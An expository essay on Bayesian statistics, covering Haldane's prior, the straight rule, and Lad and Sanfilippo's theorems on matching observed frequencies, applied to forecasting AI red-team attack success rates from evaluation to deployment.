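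With hundreds of attempts and moderate values of α and β, the gap is small. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) compares the whole distributions of belief that a Beta rule and exact matching produce after the data. It uses the gap as a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions and adds an upper bound. For Laplace's rule and 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, the bounds are 0.00098 and 0.00100, so the distance is about a tenth of a percentage point of success rate. That matters little for the next attempt, but it is about a tenth of the forecast, and it would be a larger fraction with fewer successes.

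### Haldane's prior

As α and β shrink towards zero, the Beta rule approaches a/N. It is tempting to set both to zero and have a rule that matches exactly and extends for ever. The density then becomes proportional to

1/[θ(1 − θ)],

which is known as Haldane's prior, after the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane. It is not a probability distribution, because the area under the curve is infinite at both ends and no rescaling can make it equal 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper.

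You can still apply Bayes' rule formally to Haldane's prior, even though the prior is improper. If the N trials include both successes and failures, the posterior is a proper Beta distribution with parameters a and N − a, where a is the number of successes, and its mean is exactly the observed frequency, a/N. If the trials are all successes or all failures, the posterior is also improper and gives no usable forecast.

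The finite case follows the same pattern. Putting Haldane's prior into the coin-toss formula for N + 1 attempts gives a successes a weight of (N + 1)/[a(N + 1 − a)] when 1 ≤ a ≤ N, and an infinite weight when a = 0 or a = N + 1. At any one sample size, a forecaster can replace the two infinite weights with ordinary probabilities and get one of the beliefs in Theorem 1, but no such replacement works for all sample sizes together.

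Bioche and Druilhet (2013), in *Approximation of improper priors*, set α and β both to 1/n and let n grow. If success rates of exactly 0 and 1 are excluded, the limit is Haldane's prior. If they are included, the limit is a probability of one half that every attempt fails and one half that every attempt succeeds. A forecaster who matches the observed frequency at every count takes on this belief.

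Suppose a forecaster stops short of the limit and uses α = β = 0.001. After 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, the forecast is 1.0001%, almost exactly the observed 1%. But before the evaluation, this forecaster gave only about a 0.5% probability that the success rate was between 1% and 99%. The forecaster also gave a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the first two attempts would have different outcomes, and about 1 in 20,000 that exactly 10 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed. Under Laplace's rule, every number of successes from 0 to 1,000 has the same chance, 1 in 1,001.

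Haldane's prior also doesn't specify how belief is divided between the two ends. *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (2019) shows that the split depends on how α and β go to zero. If they stay equal, each end gets half. If α is always 1% of their sum, 99% of the belief goes to the end where attacks never work and 1% to the end where they always do. After any record with both successes and failures, the forecast approaches a/N in both cases, so you can't tell from it which split the forecaster started with.

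(Haldane's name is also attached to a different idea. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss a rule he published in 1932, which sets aside a separate probability for the hypothesis that every instance is alike and spreads the rest evenly over the possible rates. That rule doesn't match observed frequencies.)

### The straight rule and its critics

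Philosophers discussed frequency matching long before AI red-teaming existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction* lists it among the basic forms of inductive inference. Philosophers usually call it the straight rule and associate it above all with Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a relative frequency in the long run.

Rudolf Carnap made the main objection in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). If three individuals have been observed and all have a certain property, the rule gives a probability of 1 that the next will have it, which Carnap found hardly acceptable. The inversion formula strengthens the objection by showing that the problem extends beyond small samples and extreme records. A forecaster who makes this prediction and also matches the observed frequency in every other case must assign zero probability to every mixed result, at any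 sample size.

Carnap did not want to go back to Laplace's rule, which leads to contradictions when applied to every property alike. For example, suppose that each attempt on a model ends in refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Before any data, Laplace's rule gives each of these a probability of 1/2, and the three add up to 1.5. Carnap's own formula was

(a + w)/(N + k),

where k is the number of basic kinds of individual that the language can distinguish and w is the number of those kinds covered by the property. (This w has nothing to do with the total probability of mixed counts above.) With one kind for each of the three outcomes, every outcome starts at 1/3 and the contradiction disappears. For a single property the formula is a Beta rule with α = w and β = k − w. The forecast always lies between w/k, which comes from the language alone, and the observed frequency, and it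 moves towards the frequency as the sample grows.

Carnap later replaced this single formula with a range of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that a parameter, λ, sets how quickly the forecasts approach the observed frequency. In a Beta rule, this parameter is α + β. When it is large, the forecast stays close to its initial value even after many observations, and when it is zero, the result is the straight rule.

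A defender of the straight rule can reply that a/N estimates a long-run frequency, as Reichenbach held, and was never meant as a degree of belief. On this view, a sensible estimate after 1,000 attempts need not come from a coherent set of bets made before the first attempt. According to *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, Carnap answered that when people say a batter has a 0.3 probability of a hit this time, they have in mind an estimate of a relative frequency, and that such an estimate is itself an average weighted by degrees of confirmation.

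The reply works for someone who only reports that 1% of attempts succeeded, or who offers 1% as an estimate and concludes nothing further, but not for someone who uses 1% as the probability that the next attack will succeed, for instance to set an insurance premium. If that person regards the attempts as exchangeable and would have used the observed frequency in the same way for any count that included both successes and failures, then Theorem 1 describes what they believed before the test.

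## Over what range of sample sizes can the match be kept?

Most people who predict the observed frequency would not do so at every mixed count. They do it when the figure looks plausible and adjust it when it doesn't. Lad and Sanfilippo turn this habit into a rule. For an evaluation of N attempts, the forecaster picks a lowest count a1, a highest count a2, a floor pL and a cap pU, and then makes three commitments:

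- p(a, N) = a/N for every count from a1 to a2.
- The forecast never falls as the number of successes rises.
- The forecast is at least pL after no successes and at most pU after N successes.

The window is the range of counts from a1 to a2. Lad and Sanfilippo illustrate the rule with a beekeeper who owns thousands of hives. A month into spring, the beekeeper inspects 100 of them and counts those in which the bees have built a cell for a new queen. If between 25 and 60 hives have one, the beekeeper uses the observed frequency as the probability that the next hive will too. If the count is outside that window, the beekeeper moves the forecast from the observed frequency back towards the window, and never forecasts below 10% or above 70%.

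Someone might hold such a rule because they know enough to distrust a count of 3 but not enough to correct a count of 35. They need not be certain that the rate lies between 25% and 60%. Lad and Sanfilippo think the rule describes what statisticians of both main schools do in practice. Those who normally report the sample frequency start to doubt the data when the figure looks strange, and Bayesians often adopt a figure they hear on a subject they haven't considered.

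A red team could reason the same way. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and will use the observed frequency without adjustment if it gets between 10 and 100 successes. A count of zero might mean the attackers did unusually poorly, and a count of 600 might mean the judge is broken, so the team sets a floor of 0.2% and a cap of 20%.

### What the window leaves open

Inside the window, the inversion formula still makes the probability of a successes in N + 1 attempts proportional to 1/[a(N + 1 − a)], but only for a from a1 to a2 + 1. The red team must therefore still think 10 successes about nine times as probable as 100. It no longer has to think 10 successes exactly as probable as 991, which was one of the strangest consequences of matching at every mixed count.

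The beekeeper has 101 forecasts to make, one for each count from 0 to 100, and the rule fixes only the 36 inside the window. Lad and Sanfilippo compare four ways of filling in the rest. In the Linear version, the forecast rises in a straight line from the floor to the lower edge of the window, and from the upper edge to the cap. The Quartic version replaces these straight lines with smooth curves. In the Strict version, the forecast stays at 25% for every count below the window and at 60% for every count above it. In the Weak version, it drops to the floor as soon as the count falls below the window and jumps to the cap as soon as the count rises above it.

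The choice matters most in the Weak version. With a cap of 70%, the beekeeper's belief is concentrated on success rates between 4% and 18%, entirely outside the window. Raising the cap to 83% moves most of the belief to rates between 75% and 95%. Lad and Sanfilippo include this version as an extreme case and don't find it realistic, but it shows that a sensible-looking window guarantees very little about the belief behind it. This is less of a problem in the Linear version, where about 65% of the belief is on rates between 25% and 60%.

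### Smaller samples

What does the rule at N imply for smaller samples? The condition from Fortini and Petrone that the next two results be equally likely in either order applies at every sample size, so it connects each size to the next. Let s be the forecast after a successes in N attempts, and t the forecast after a + 1. One size down, the forecast after a successes must then be

s / (1 − t + s).

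If s and t both match the frequency, so does this forecast, which is why matching at every mixed count extended to every smaller sample size. Two neighbouring matches at N also produce one match at N − 1 when the window is limited.

The window therefore loses its top count at every step down. The beekeeper matches at counts 25 to 60 after 100 hives, 25 to 59 after 99, and 25 to 58 after 98. This continues until only one match is left. In general, exact matching survives down to a sample size of

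N − (a2 − a1),

which is 100 − 35 = 65 for the beekeeper. At that size the only forecast that must match is the one after 25 successes, 25/65 or about 38%. Below 65, the window requires no exact match. This is Lad and Sanfilippo's Theorem 3, which also shows that the forecasts still never fall as successes rise and that the floor and cap still hold.

The range of forecasts can only narrow as the sample size decreases, and can only stay the same or widen as it increases. This is because each forecast is an average of the two forecasts it could turn into after one more attempt, weighted by their probabilities, and an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages.

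A graph also shows why matches propagate. Lad and Sanfilippo write each forecast in the form (a + α)/(N + α + β), as if it came from a Beta rule with α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. The pairs of α and β that give the same forecast form a line on the graph. The lines for two neighbouring forecasts cross at a single point, and the line for the forecast one size down must also pass through that point. A forecast matches the frequency exactly when its line goes through the origin, where α and β are both zero. So if two of the three forecasts match the frequency, the third does too.

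### One more attempt

The same argument works in the other direction, with less welcome results. Suppose the beekeeper matches at counts a1 to a2 after N hives and wants to match at just one count, a, after N + 1, where a lies in the same range. Let x be the forecast after a + 1 successes in N + 1 hives. The formula, moved up one size, requires

a/N = [a/(N + 1)] / [1 − x + a/(N + 1)].

The denominator must therefore equal N/(N + 1), which gives x = (a + 1)/(N + 1). So the forecast at the next count, a + 1, must match too. The same argument then applies from a + 1 and continues up to a2 + 1, one count beyond the old window.

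For the counts below a, let y be the forecast after a − 1 successes in N + 1 hives. The formula now requires

(a − 1)/N = y / [1 − a/(N + 1) + y],

and the solution is y = (a − 1)/(N + 1). Repeating this step leads down to a1. A single match at N + 1 therefore forces a match at every count from a1 to a2 + 1. This is Theorem 4. Corollary 1 applies it repeatedly: after K more attempts, a forecaster who has kept matching must match at every count from a1 to a2 + K.

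For the beekeeper, the window after 101 hives runs from 25 to 61, or 24.8% to 60.4% as frequencies. This is slightly wider at both ends than the original 25% to 60%.

After 100 hives, the beekeeper matches the observed frequency whenever there are at least 25 successes and at least 40 failures. By Theorem 3 and Corollary 1, the same condition applies at every other sample size. Exact matching therefore begins at 65 hives, the smallest sample that can contain 25 successes and 40 failures. Coherence turns the window, which the forecaster thought of as a range of frequencies, into two minimum counts. These counts become a smaller fraction of the sample as it grows.

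| Hives inspected | Counts at which the forecast must match | As frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25 | 38.5% |
| 80 | 25 to 40 | 31.3% to 50% |
| 100 | 25 to 60 | 25% to 60% |
| 133 | 25 to 93 | 18.8% to 69.9% |
| 250 | 25 to 210 | 10% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 25 to 960 | 2.5% to 96% |
| 100,000 | 25 to 99,960 | 0.025% to 99.96% |

Coherence allows the beekeeper to avoid this by not matching at 101, but the resulting forecasts would be odd. If the forecast after a successes in N + 1 hives misses the frequency by some amount d, the formula requires the next forecast up to miss it in the opposite direction, by d × (N − a)/a. The misses therefore alternate between too high and too low across the whole window. Since the forecasts are not supposed to fall as successes rise, no miss can be larger than about half a percentage point, and misses near the edges of the window must be far smaller. A beekeeper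 who matches exactly at 100 and wants sensible-looking forecasts at 101 therefore has to come very close to matching there too.

Skipping sizes doesn't help much either. Suppose the beekeeper matches at 100 and again at 134, for frequencies between 25% and 60%, and makes no commitment about the sizes in between. At 134 those frequencies correspond to counts 34 to 80. By Theorem 3, there must then be matches at every size down to 101, where the counts 34 to 47 must match. Theorem 4 then applies at 101 and every later size, so the window at 134 runs from 25 to 94, as it would if the beekeeper had matched at every size in between.

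### How far a fixed floor and cap allow the rule to go

The widening window eventually runs into the floor or the cap. Lad and Sanfilippo don't calculate when this happens, but it follows directly from Corollary 1. At a larger sample size N′, the lowest forecast that must match is a1/N′. It can't be below the floor, so

N′ ≤ a1/pL.

The highest forecast that must match is 1 − (N − a2)/N′, because there are N − a2 failures at the top of the window. It can't be above the cap, so

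N′ ≤ (N − a2)/(1 − pU).

For the beekeeper, the floor sets a limit of 25/0.10 = 250 hives, and the cap sets a lower limit of 40/0.30, which rounds down to 133. After 134 hives, the beekeeper would have to forecast 94/134, or 70.1%, just over the 70% cap. The beekeeper can therefore match exactly only from 65 to 133 hives without changing the rule.

For the red team with 1,000 attempts, exact matching is possible down to 1,000 − 90 = 910 attempts. The floor would allow it up to 10/0.002 = 5,000, but the cap limits it to 900/0.80 = 1,125. At that size the window runs from 10 to 225 successes, and 225/1,125 is exactly 20%. So the rule for attack success rates of 1% to 10% can be kept as stated only for samples of 910 to 1,125 attempts.

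Those figures depend heavily on the cap. If the team raised it to 50%, the limit would be 1,800 attempts. A 90% cap would allow 9,000, but the floor would limit matching to 5,000. To keep matching up to 10,000 attempts, the team would need a floor no higher than 0.1% and a cap no lower than 91%.

If the window, floor and cap stay at the same percentages, a larger first evaluation raises both ends of the range by the same factor. The beekeeper's range runs from 0.65 to 1.33 times the size at which the rule was stated, and the red team's from 0.91 to about 1.13 times. A red team that states its rule at 100,000 attempts can match exactly between 91,000 and 112,500.

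The limit applies to the commitments taken together, so a belief that fits the rule at 100 hives may still be extendible to many more, in the sense of Konstantopoulos and Yuan, as long as the forecasts at larger sizes stop matching. *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* (2009) gives a general test for commitments that don't specify a complete set of probabilities, such as the beekeeper's. You treat each commitment as a bet the person would accept and rewrite it as a bet on the longer series. If some combination of the rewritten bets can never gain anything, the commitments don't extend.

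### Relaxing the floor and the cap

The obvious reply is that the cap should not stay fixed. If 70,000 of 100,000 hives had queen cells, a beekeeper who still refused to forecast more than about 60% would be ignoring a lot of data. Lad and Sanfilippo agree that it is natural to lower the floor and raise the cap in larger samples. Each resulting forecast looks reasonable on its own.

The problem appears when you work out the belief that would produce them all. Lad and Sanfilippo extend the beekeeper's rule from 100 hives to 100,000, with a new floor of 0.012%, a new cap of 99.998% and straight lines outside the window. The forecast must now match at every count from 25 to 60 + 99,900 = 99,960, or from 0.025% to 99.96% of the hives. (The preprint prints the upper end as 0.99940 in its text, but the caption of the accompanying graph has the correct count of 99,960.)

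The beekeeper started with a rule about moderate frequencies and now has a belief that peaks sharply at both ends. Nearly half of the probability is on success rates below 1% or above 99%. Only about 9% is on rates between 25% and 60%, compared with 65% under the Linear rule at 100 hives. Lad and Sanfilippo doubt that the beekeeper would want to assert this belief about a large population of hives, and their doubt seems reasonable.

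According to their Theorem 5, as the number of extra attempts, K, grows without limit, essentially all the probability settles on two totals, a1 − 1 and a2 + K + 1. For the beekeeper, these are 24 and 99,961 successes when the rule has been extended to 100,000 hives. This claim is too strong for forecasts that never fall as successes rise. In the example with 100,000 hives, the probability is spread over many small and many large totals, and no single total near either end has more than about a quarter of a percent. The weaker claim, that the share of probability on any fixed range of moderate rates goes to zero, is correct, though the decline is slow, as it was for matching at every mixed count.

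### Where the adherent masses come from

In the limit, the beekeeper's belief consists entirely of de Finetti's adherent masses, which are probability placed arbitrarily close to the ends of the interval but not at them. The beekeeper would give probability zero to a proportion between 1% and 99%, or even between 0.01% and 99.99%, and also to no hive having a queen cell and to every hive having one.

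The usual axioms of probability rule this out. You can split the rates between 0 and 1% into infinitely many pieces, such as 0.1% to 1%, 0.01% to 0.1% and so on. If each piece has probability zero, those axioms imply that the whole range does too, but finite additivity alone does not imply this.

The beliefs are ordinary at every finite sample size. As the sample grows, the peaks stay almost the same number of counts from the ends, so that distance shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the sample.

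The forecast matches the frequency a/N because the vanishing belief in the middle has the shape of Haldane's prior. The adherent masses alone don't determine the forecast. *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* considers sequences of proper priors whose probability drains away from every range that stops short of the ends. It proves that for any such sequence and any improper prior, another sequence has the same finitely additive limits and approaches that improper prior once the interior is rescaled. Two forecasters could therefore have identical adherent masses and very different forecasts after 30 successes in 100.

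A beekeeper who wanted to keep the rule at every sample size would match the observed frequency whenever there were at least 25 successes and 40 failures. Lad and Scozzafava found that matching at every size is incoherent when the minimum is one success and one failure. Under the usual axioms, raising the minimum doesn't make it coherent, because no ordinary belief that gives a positive probability to records meeting the minimum produces those forecasts.

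The extension has such serious drawbacks because the match must be exact. At 100 hives, Laplace's rule stays within half a percentage point of the observed frequency throughout the beekeeper's window. It extends to any sample size and always keeps 35% of the belief on rates between 25% and 60%. After 25 successes in 100, it forecasts 25.5%, and anyone willing to accept that forecast doesn't need adherent masses.

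### Stating the rule at the largest sample

Lad and Sanfilippo recommend that the beekeeper state the rule at 100,000 hives and calculate what it implies at 100, rather than state it at 100 and extend it to 100,000. The window at 100,000 runs from 25,000 to 60,000 successes, with the original floor of 10% and cap of 70%.

Exact matching now holds only down to 65,000 hives, so it doesn't hold at 100 and cannot start the chain of forced matches that caused the trouble. The forecasts at 100 are still close to the observed frequencies. On Lad and Sanfilippo's graph, the two look identical from 34% to 51% and stay close from 25% to 60%. The belief about the first 101 hives is also smooth, with a single peak.

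To see why the match is so close, let the number of hives grow while the window stays fixed between two success rates, θ1 and θ2. For the Linear and Strict versions, Theorem 6 says that the belief approaches a density proportional to

1/[θ(1 − θ)] for θ between θ1 and θ2, and zero elsewhere.

This is Haldane's prior with both ends cut off. The area under the full curve is infinite only because of the ends, so the truncated curve is an ordinary probability distribution. To make its area equal 1, you divide by

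ln[θ2/(1 − θ2)] − ln[θ1/(1 − θ1)],

which is about 1.50 for the beekeeper's 25% and 60%, and 2.40 for a window from 1% to 10%. Because it is an ordinary distribution over coins, the forecasts it produces are coherent at every sample size.

As the sample grows, the belief outside the window disappears because it occupies a fringe of counts whose width grows only with the square root of the sample size, while the window grows in proportion to the sample size. At 100,000 hives, the Linear version with a floor of 10% already has about 98% of its belief inside the window. The preprint's conclusion is right, but its proof wrongly relies on a binomial tail vanishing by the law of large numbers, when that tail tends to one half.

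With the truncated density, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency has an exact formula. Write g(θ) for θ^a × (1 − θ)^(N − a), which is the probability of a particular record with a successes if the rate is θ. Then

p(a, N) − a/N = [g(θ1) − g(θ2)] / (N × D),

where D is the integral of g(θ)/[θ(1 − θ)] from θ1 to θ2. The gap depends on how well the two edges of the window explain the record. If the observed frequency is well inside the window, both edges explain it badly and the gap is tiny. For the beekeeper, the forecast after 34 successes in 100 is 34.3%, and after 51 it is 50.6%. At the edges the gap is larger: 28.6% after 25 successes and 56.1% after 60.

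As the sample grows, the edges fit any record from inside the window less well, so the match improves. By contrast, when the rule was extended upwards from 100, larger samples made the match worse.

However, this remedy conflicts with the beekeeper's original statement that the window was not a claim about where the true rate lies. In the limit, the window becomes such a claim, because the density outside it is zero. At 100 hives, the lowest and highest possible forecasts have moved from the stated 10% and 70% to about 25% and 60%. Even if none of the first 100 hives had a queen cell, the forecast for the next would be 25.7%.

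The same treatment of the red team's rule, with the window fixed at 1% to 10%, gives these forecasts after 1,000 attempts:

| Successes in 1,000 attempts | Observed frequency | Forecast for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.09% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.27% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.00% |
| 50 | 5% | 5.00% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.26% |

Between 20 and 50 successes, the team can report the observed frequency and be coherent to two decimal places. But its forecast would stay above 1% after 1,000 failures in a row, or any larger number. A team that thinks the true rate might be one in a thousand, or one in a million, must include those rates in the window from the start. But each tenfold reduction in the lower edge adds a range of rates with about as much probability as the range from 1% to 10%. The lower edge then largely determines the forecast when there are few or no successes.

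## Does a forecast from evaluation to deployment inherit the failure?

The beekeeper's trouble began with wanting to match the observed frequency at more than one sample size. A red team that reports one success in 100 attempts has matched it at only one size. Whether the team's deployment forecast involves larger sizes depends on what the team wants to predict.

Suppose all N + M attempts are exchangeable. Lad and Sanfilippo deal almost entirely with the next event, and mention only at the end that the same calculations could give probabilities for a population's total. They write about beehives and do not discuss AI evaluations, so applying their theorems to red-team forecasts is an inference.

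### The expected number of successes

Under exchangeability, every deployment attempt has the same chance of success, p(a, N), so the expected number of successes in M attempts is M × p(a, N). After one success in 100, a forecaster who matches the frequency expects one success in the next 100 attempts and 100 in the next 10,000.

This calculation uses one forecast at one sample size, so it doesn't depend on what the forecaster would say after 101 attempts or would have said after two successes in 100. A single such commitment also extends to any M. For instance, the Beta rule with α = 1 and β = 99 gives (1 + 1)/(100 + 100) = 1% after one success in 100, and it is coherent at every sample size. The expected number therefore does not inherit the problem, however long the deployment. A forecaster who would also have matched the observed frequency at every other mixed count after 100 attempts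 does hold the odd beliefs of Theorem 1, but those beliefs are already present at N = 100, and a larger M adds nothing to them.

Forecasting the expected number doesn't require full exchangeability. Fortini and Petrone describe a weaker condition, under which all future results have the same distribution given the past, although the order of results may matter. Equivalently, today's forecast is always the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. They also recount that de Finetti defended the frequentist habit of applying an observed frequency to every later trial as "permissible" in large samples, because under exchangeability the forecast and the frequency converge.

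A company whose losses are proportional to the number of successful attacks can therefore work out its expected loss from the 1% alone, but not how much to hold in reserve for a bad year.

### The chance of no further success

The chance of a clean run is a product of one-step forecasts, in which the count of successes stays at a while the sample grows:

P(no success in M attempts) = [1 − p(a, N)] × [1 − p(a, N + 1)] × … × [1 − p(a, N + M − 1)].

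The formula uses the rule at every sample size from N to N + M − 1. With one success in 100 and a forecaster who keeps matching, the product is

(99/100) × (100/101) × … × (98 + M)/(99 + M) = 99/(99 + M),

since each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. A forecaster who treats 1% as the known rate gets 0.99^M instead.

For M = 100, the two forecasters' probabilities of a clean deployment are 0.50 and 0.37, a difference that may not change anyone's decision. For M = 10,000, both forecasters expect exactly 100 successes, but one puts the probability of a clean deployment at 0.0098, or about 1 in 100, and the other puts it at about 10^−44, which is practically impossible.

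The gap arises because a forecaster who keeps matching the observed frequency lowers the forecast after each failed attempt. After 9,900 failed attempts in a row, the forecast has fallen from 1% to 0.01%. If the record contains *a* successes, the chance that the next *M* attempts all fail eventually falls in proportion to 1/*M*^*a*, whereas under a fixed rate it falls exponentially. With *a* = 1, it falls so slowly that the expected wait for the next success is infinite, even though the chance of success on the next attempt is 1%.

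The table adds a third forecaster, who uses the Beta rule with α = 1 and β = 99. All three have seen one success in 100 attempts and give the next attempt a 1% chance of success.

| Forecaster | Chance of a clean run, M = 100 | Chance of a clean run, M = 10,000 | Expected successes, M = 10,000 | Standard deviation of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a 1% rate | 37% | 2 × 10^−44 | 100 | 10 |
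| Beta rule, α = 1, β = 99 | 44% | 0.04% | 100 | 71 |
| Matches at every later size | 50% | 0.98% | 100 | 99 |

These three are not the only possibilities. Someone could think there is a 99% chance that no further attempt will succeed and a 1% chance that all of them will. Someone else could be sure that exactly 1% of the further attempts will succeed. Both beliefs are coherent after one success in 100 attempts, and both imply a 1% chance of success on the next attempt. So when M is 100 or 10,000, a 1% forecast for the next attempt is compatible with any chance of a clean run from zero to 99%.

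The chance of a clean run therefore inherits the problem if the forecaster sets the later values by matching the observed frequency. The formula uses only one count at each sample size, but coherence then requires matching at other counts too, as in Theorem 4. For example, a forecaster who says 1/100 now and would say 1/101 if the next attempt fails must say 2/101 if it succeeds. For M = 10,000, the matches after 10,099 attempts cover every count from 1 to 10,000, or frequencies from 0.01% to 99%.

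Treating the observed rate as known does not solve the problem. Suppose a red team always fixes the rate at the frequency it observed in its first 100 attempts, and it sees two successes in 101 attempts. Its forecast is 2% if both successes came in the first 100 attempts, but 1% if the second came on attempt 101. The forecast depends on the order of the results, which contradicts exchangeability. The 0.99^M figure is consistent only for someone like Ann, who was certain of the 1% rate before the test.

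### The spread of the deployment rate

The standard deviation of the deployment success rate needs less of the rule than you might expect. Let p be the current forecast, p(a, N), and let p⁺ be p(a + 1, N + 1), the forecast if the next attempt succeeds. Any two further attempts both succeed with probability p × p⁺, so their covariance is p × (p⁺ − p). The variance of the success rate over M further attempts is then

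p(1 − p)/M + (1 − 1/M) × p × (p⁺ − p).

The first term comes from chance variation between individual attempts and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from uncertainty about the rate that all the attempts share, so a longer deployment doesn't reduce it. The size of this second term depends on how much one more success would change the forecast.

After one more success, a forecaster who keeps matching the observed frequency would move from 1% to 2/101, or 1.98%. Over a long deployment, this gives a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points, about as large as the forecast. Under the Beta rule, the same success would move the forecast to 3/201, or 1.49%, and the standard deviation would be 0.70 points. For someone certain of the rate, the forecast wouldn't move and the second term would be zero.

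Fortini and Petrone prove a similar large-sample result. They approximate the width of the belief about the long-run frequency from how far each past result moved the forecast. A rule that hardly responds to new data therefore implies great confidence about the long-run frequency, whether or not its user intended that.

Calculating the standard deviation requires one forecast beyond size N, but calculating the full distribution requires many more. Over 10,000 further attempts, a forecaster certain of a 1% success rate expects between about 80 and 120 successes with 95% probability. A forecaster who keeps matching the observed frequency expects between 2 and about 370 with the same probability. This second forecaster sees a 5% chance of more than 300 successes, while the first would consider 300 practically impossible. The spread therefore inherits the problem, just as the chance of a clean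 run does.

You can find the distribution for any rule by simulation, as Fortini and Petrone suggest for a related purpose. You draw the next result with the probability the rule gives, add it to the record, apply the rule again, and continue to the end of deployment. Repeating this a few thousand times shows which totals the rule makes likely, and the rule's user may realize that they don't believe those totals.

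### A defence of matching after a mixed record

A forecaster who has seen one success in 100 attempts can reply that this is no cause for alarm. Once a record contains both successes and failures, Haldane's prior gives a proper Beta(a, N − a) posterior, here Beta(1, 99). Matching the observed frequency at every later sample size then amounts to updating this Beta distribution, so the forecaster's beliefs about deployment are coherent for any M. On this view, the only problems are the belief before the test and records with no successes or no failures.

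Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, one of them marked. We repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another ball of the same kind. The chance of drawing a marked ball always equals the current fraction of marked balls in the urn, which is frequency matching, and the sequence of draws is exchangeable.

Survey statisticians use this scheme to fill in the part of a population they haven't sampled, and call it the Polya posterior. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, describes its assumption as "unseen are like the seen" and reports that it behaves reasonably under simple random sampling. He adds that it is unclear how to handle more complex designs, such as sampling in several stages. A red team that chooses targets and then makes several attempts at each is sampling in stages.

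Meeden (2011), commenting on Rao's paper in *Discussion of "Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice"*, explains that the Polya posterior comes from a sequence of priors rather than a single one. Roughly, the first prior handles samples in which every result is the same, and a later one handles mixed samples. Meeden points out that this construction can be used to prove many standard estimators admissible, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well for every possible population and better for some. A statistician can therefore defend an estimate like a/N without claiming to hold a single coherent belief that covers every record.

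A coherentist, who judges forecasts by whether all of a person's probabilities fit together, will ask where the Beta(1, 99) came from. The Beta priors with α = β = 1/n in *Approximation of improper priors* support an argument for each side. As the defender says, their posteriors after a mixed record of successes and failures approach Beta(a, N − a) as n grows. But the priors themselves approach a limit that puts half the probability on a success rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1. A mixed record is impossible under that limit, so no posterior exists for it.

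When α and β are small but above zero, the record is possible but very improbable. If both are one millionth, the forecaster had given one success in 100 attempts a probability of about 1 in 2 million. The coherentist concludes that the defender is conditioning on something they had considered almost impossible.

This answer is weaker for a finite deployment. A forecaster who matches at every mixed count up to a horizon of 10,100 attempts can give one success in the first 100 a probability as high as

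(100/198) / H(10,099),

where H is the harmonic sum from Theorem 1. That is about 5%. At a horizon of a billion attempts, the ceiling is still 2.4%. Laplace's rule gives the same record only 1 chance in 101. So at any horizon a real deployment could reach, it isn't true that matching makes the record almost impossible. It becomes impossible only for someone who wants to match for ever.

The coherentist has a better argument, based on what else the forecaster must have believed. Suppose the forecaster promises to match the observed frequency only from this record onward, for M = 10,000. Inverting the forecasts then fixes the relative probability of every total from 1 to 10,001 successes. Before the test, the forecaster must therefore have considered 99 successes in the first 100 attempts at least a third as probable as one success. That is nearly as hard to accept as the symmetry between low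 and high counts in Theorem 1. With M = 100, the same promise has no such consequence, because the totals it covers stop at 101 out of 200, or about half.

The defence therefore works best for a single forecast after a mixed record. A forecaster who had no opinion before the evaluation can adopt Beta(1, 99) now and be consistent from then on. The defence works much less well for a policy written in advance, such as a company's safety procedures, and meant to be used on the next model whatever the result. Such a policy has to cover zero successes, a common result with well-defended models, for which Haldane's prior gives no usable forecast. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) argues that a statistician can keep the improper posterior and continue updating it consistently, but that doesn't help with forecasting until the first success.

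### The frequentist's objection

A frequentist, much like a defender of the straight rule, may object to the whole exercise because 1% is an estimate and not a degree of belief. Neither the estimate nor a confidence interval around it commits anyone to a predictive rule. Lad and Sanfilippo consider it a problem for frequentist estimates that forced matches spread to smaller samples. But they treat the estimate as a conditional probability for the next event, which the frequentist declines to assert.

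The objection is correct but limited. A standard 95% confidence interval for one success in 100 attempts is 0.025% to 5.4%. If attempts are independent and share one success rate, intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, whatever that rate is. None of the theorems about matching contradicts this.

The chance of no success in 10,000 further attempts in deployment is 8% at the lower end of the interval and about 10^−243 at the upper end. Even for 100 further attempts, the chance ranges from 97.5% to 0.4%. The interval gives no weights for averaging these values, so it doesn't yield a single probability that an insurer could use to set a price.

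The plug-in method treats the estimate of 1% as exact, ignoring its sampling error. According to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020), the resulting error in coverage (how often the interval contains the future value) normally shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows. That result applies to regular problems, such as predicting one new observation.

When the number of future trials grows along with the sample, the error need not disappear. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) proves this for products still in service. In one example, six aircraft bearing cages had failed, 1,697 were still running, and managers wanted to know how many would fail in the next year. For such problems, a plug-in bound with a nominal coverage above 50% covers the true count less often than it should, even with unlimited data. The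 coverage of a one-sided bound gets closer to 50% as uncertainty about the rate increasingly outweighs the randomness of individual failures.

Their theorem concerns lifetimes, so extending it to attack attempts is an inference. If attempts are independent with one fixed rate and both evaluation and deployment produce many successes, the same reasoning gives a nominal 95% plug-in interval an actual coverage of about

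2Φ(1.96/√(1 + M/N)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If deployment is as long as the evaluation, coverage is 83%. At ten times the length it is 45%, and at a hundred times 15%. In simulated clinical trials, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) also found that plug-in intervals covered future counts less often than intervals from a bootstrap, which resamples or simulates data to allow for sampling error. At longer horizons the plug-in coverage stayed below the nominal level.

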